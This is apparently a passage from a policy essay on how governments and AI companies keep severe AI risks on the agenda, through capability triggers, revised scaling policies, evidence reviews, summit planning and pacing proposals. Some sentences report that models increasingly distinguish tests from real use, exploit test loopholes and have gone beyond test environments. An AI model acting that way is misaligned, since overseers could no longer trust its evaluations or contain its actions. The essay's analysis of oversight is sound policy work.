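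Even a good forecast can give a date beyond the period an office considers. The UK's main risk register looks five years ahead, which covers a danger expected in 2030 but not one expected in 2040. That gives advocates a reason to emphasise the earliest plausible date, as the newspapers did in 2018, and means that a correct forecast of 2040 may be ignored until the mid-2030s. Forecasters could reduce both problems by publishing a probability for each of several years, such as 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040. An emergency planner could then use the 2030 figure, and a ministry planning power stations or schools could use the 2040 figure.

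## How can risks without a date stay on a dated agenda?

A severe AI risk can stay in front of officials without a dated forecast. Companies or governments can promise to act when a model reaches a stated ability. Scientists can review the evidence between summits, and successive summit hosts can plan together. Governments can also rank risks by urgency and possible consequences, whether or not the risks have deadlines. Of these approaches, only promises tied to a model's abilities have much of a record, because AI companies have made them since 2023.

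### Rules that apply when a model reaches a stated ability

A capability trigger requires action when an AI system reaches a stated ability, whatever the date. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around such triggers in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. The old policy also included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

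Tying safeguards to a capability level suits a risk with no date, because nobody has to guess whether a model will reach the level in 2025 or 2030. It has also changed what companies do. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous biological and chemical content. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that must add safeguards unless it can show a model is below the level has to act even when the evidence is unclear.

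The evidence is often unclear. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it wrote that preset levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

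Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The new version's threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers noted that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI's overall abilities, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the second. The two can differ a lot, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

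### When companies move the threshold

A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it made a much larger change, separating what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It cited ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company might be unable to provide alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read this as Anthropic "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to admit this openly than to break the commitments quietly later.

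Part of the replacement follows a schedule. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also has a roadmap of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done so by 2 April, 37 days after publishing the policy, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launches are easy to count, but the result that matters is making models hard to steal.

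The older policy also needed a calendar, because a trigger has no effect until someone tests for it. Anthropic originally promised tests every three months. In the first year it finished one round three days late, saying the extra time had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them published in less than five months.

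Frequent revision is not necessarily bad, since a company should correct a badly worded threshold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to measure the direction of the changes by comparing successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. With those included, the share of changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to just under half. That is less alarming, but a new promise does not necessarily make up for a lost one.

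When companies published some account of what they had changed, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from it. Google DeepMind, for example, once set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research compared with 2020–2024 rates, such as by doubling them. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new wording makes it harder for outsiders to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

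Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed fairly well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had properly announced the change, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes deliberately.

### Could everyone use the same threshold?

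Triggers are harder to enforce when rivals set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would cause. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs tests. Companies also rely heavily on private tests, so outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

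Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the harm becomes $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. If the new success rate is 1.5% instead, the model has added $125 million, and if it is 3%, $350 million. A regulator that limits added harm to $200 million would need to know the success rate before the model's release, probably more precisely than anyone could.

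Anterola and colleagues stress that the numbers in their cyber model are illustrative. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they would measure whether progress has sped up compared with its past trend, and they think a common threshold is already workable. The drawback for prevention is that an acceleration can be detected only after it has begun.

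Governments have sometimes acted in response to what a model can do. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber abilities. Neither request depended on a summit or a target year. A government that acts case by case can respond to abilities nobody listed in advance, but developers cannot know what will prompt a request, and a later administration may make none.

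Regular reports can also back up a trigger. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes this for models that companies use internally. If a change undermines a company's argument that its use of a model is safe, the company would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. It would also report every three months, in case small changes had added up to a large one. This looks better than either rule alone, since the regular report does not depend on the company noticing that a change has met the trigger.

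### Reviewing the evidence between summits

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only risks that arise from the most capable systems, and leaves out subjects such as copyright and environmental effects that the first edition covered. Severe risks therefore have their own report, even when a summit host prefers other subjects.

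In a foreword to the first interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks. That update came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities, and a second in November covered safeguards and risk management. Even so, governments waited nine months for the first update.

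The UN's panel warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work. More frequent reviews bring existing findings to policymakers sooner, but they cannot supply missing evidence. Testing before release has also become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

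A review can also fail because nobody has to respond to it. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps it win support from so many governments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that mentioned dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, but the New Delhi declaration, issued the same month, left out the word "risk". Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, expert reviews feed into a procedure that can change binding dates.

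### A shared agenda for successive hosts

In their memo on the summit series, Velasco and colleagues proposed that three successive hosts plan together, as successive holders of the EU Council's presidency do, and agree on an 18-month agenda so that work carries over from one host to the next. Core members would choose hosts two years in advance. At each summit, the countries most involved in developing or governing advanced AI would set the agenda for a track on that subject, and the host would set the agenda for a track on AI's public benefits. Between summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier commitments and discuss new science.

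An interim meeting of this kind could have followed up on the risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul. Someone would have had to report on the work or explain why none had been done.

Governments have adopted only parts of the plan. The United Arab Emirates' role as co-chair in Geneva gives two successive hosts a reason to coordinate, but no host is required to keep a separate track on advanced AI. Switzerland, the next host, is not among the 15 countries that the memo provisionally listed as core members alongside the EU, so under the proposed rules it could not have bid to host.

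The timetable would also need changing. In the EU, three six-month presidencies cover 18 months. AI summits took place roughly every six months when Velasco and colleagues were writing, but New Delhi and Geneva are 16 months apart, so an 18-month plan would barely cover the gap between them. A plan covering three summits would now have to last about three years, and they warn that a shared agenda can make it harder for hosts to respond to new developments.

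A more basic weakness is that each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces. If Britain, South Korea and France had planned together in 2024, the French government could still have preferred to focus on investment and access to AI. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that sustained political will is more important than any particular structure. Shared planning would make dropping a subject more awkward but could not prevent it.

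### Ranking by urgency and consequences

Officials could also stop using dates to decide what comes first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers one way. The organisation is based in China, and the writing group was mostly Chinese, with a Cambridge researcher among its three leaders. The group judges urgency by whether harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. It judges consequences by how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

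| Urgency | Possible consequences | What officials should do first |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Contain the harm quickly |
| Lower, with time to intervene | Widespread and gradual | Monitor for years and adjust early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep ways to intervene |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

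The scheme lets a minister deal with deepfake fraud now without dropping a more severe risk, because the two call for different kinds of work. It also keeps delayed dangers on the agenda, whereas they disappear entirely from the two-year list.

But the writers set no numerical thresholds, so the ratings depend heavily on who makes them. An official who cares most about harm already happening would rate loss of control as not very urgent and might settle for monitoring it. Another who cares most about the time left to intervene would demand tests before release. The writers lean towards the stricter response. They want caution in developing AI that could lead to superintelligence until people have shown that it is safe and controllable, and they cite cases in which models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems.

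The evidence for the ratings also favours harms that can be counted. It draws on a database of AI incidents in the media, which grew from about 2,700 records in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The database has many records of fraud and fake content but little on disasters that have not happened. The writers' own assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments would be rating risks with poor information. No government is yet known to have used this scheme to set its agenda.

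### Two proposals to pace AI

In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed rules that tie the speed of development to what models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

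The wait has a fixed length but no fixed date, like the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois. Evaluators would get some time with each much stronger model, however quickly models arrive. The wait is modest, since at the UN panel's rate the tasks agents can handle would grow by about 20% to 70% in 60 to 90 days. It may be too short for questions such as biological risk, which need long laboratory studies. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger".

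On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

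To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. The measure is useful because researchers can compare any models with it, provided everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way.

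Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since a company could keep its perplexity just above the limit and make the model far more capable by other means.

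Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the argument has independent support. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, when it mainly learns to predict text. The objection also applies, at least partly, to legal thresholds based on training computation. Measures closer to what people worry about also have limits. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, cautions that its figures beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain.

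### What would count as success

Capability triggers depend much less on the calendar, because they can apply in a month with no summit, election or legal deadline. They still depend on good indicators, perhaps even more than agendas do. An official can put loss of control on an agenda without a good indicator, but a trigger without one may never go off. Companies and governments can reduce this weakness by requiring safeguards whenever tests fail to rule out a danger, and by letting outsiders run the tests. Some harmless models would then be subject to safeguards they didn't need.

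| Design | Closest thing to a success so far | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability triggers | Stricter safeguards at Anthropic in 2025 | A company takes a costly step at a level it set beforehand, and outsiders confirm that the model reached it |
| Evidence reviews | Two interim updates in late 2025 | A government changes a rule or budget between summits because of a finding |
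| Shared summit agenda | The next host but one co-chairs in Geneva | A host finishes safety work that it would not have chosen itself |
| Ranking by urgency and consequences | None known in government | Separate teams rate the same risk alike, and staff or money then moves |
| Waiting periods and capability limits | None, as both are proposals | Tests during a wait change a developer's plans, and the yardstick still tracks ability once companies know it counts |

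Some of these tests would take little time or money. Two ministries could rate the same ten risks separately and compare their answers within a month. Companies could give an outside group their older models to see whether perplexity ranks them in the same order as tests of cyber or research skills, though that would not show what happens once there is a reason to cheat. The shared agenda will take longest to judge. If the Geneva summit leaves safety work unfinished in June 2027, the United Arab Emirates will have to decide in 2028 whether to take it up.
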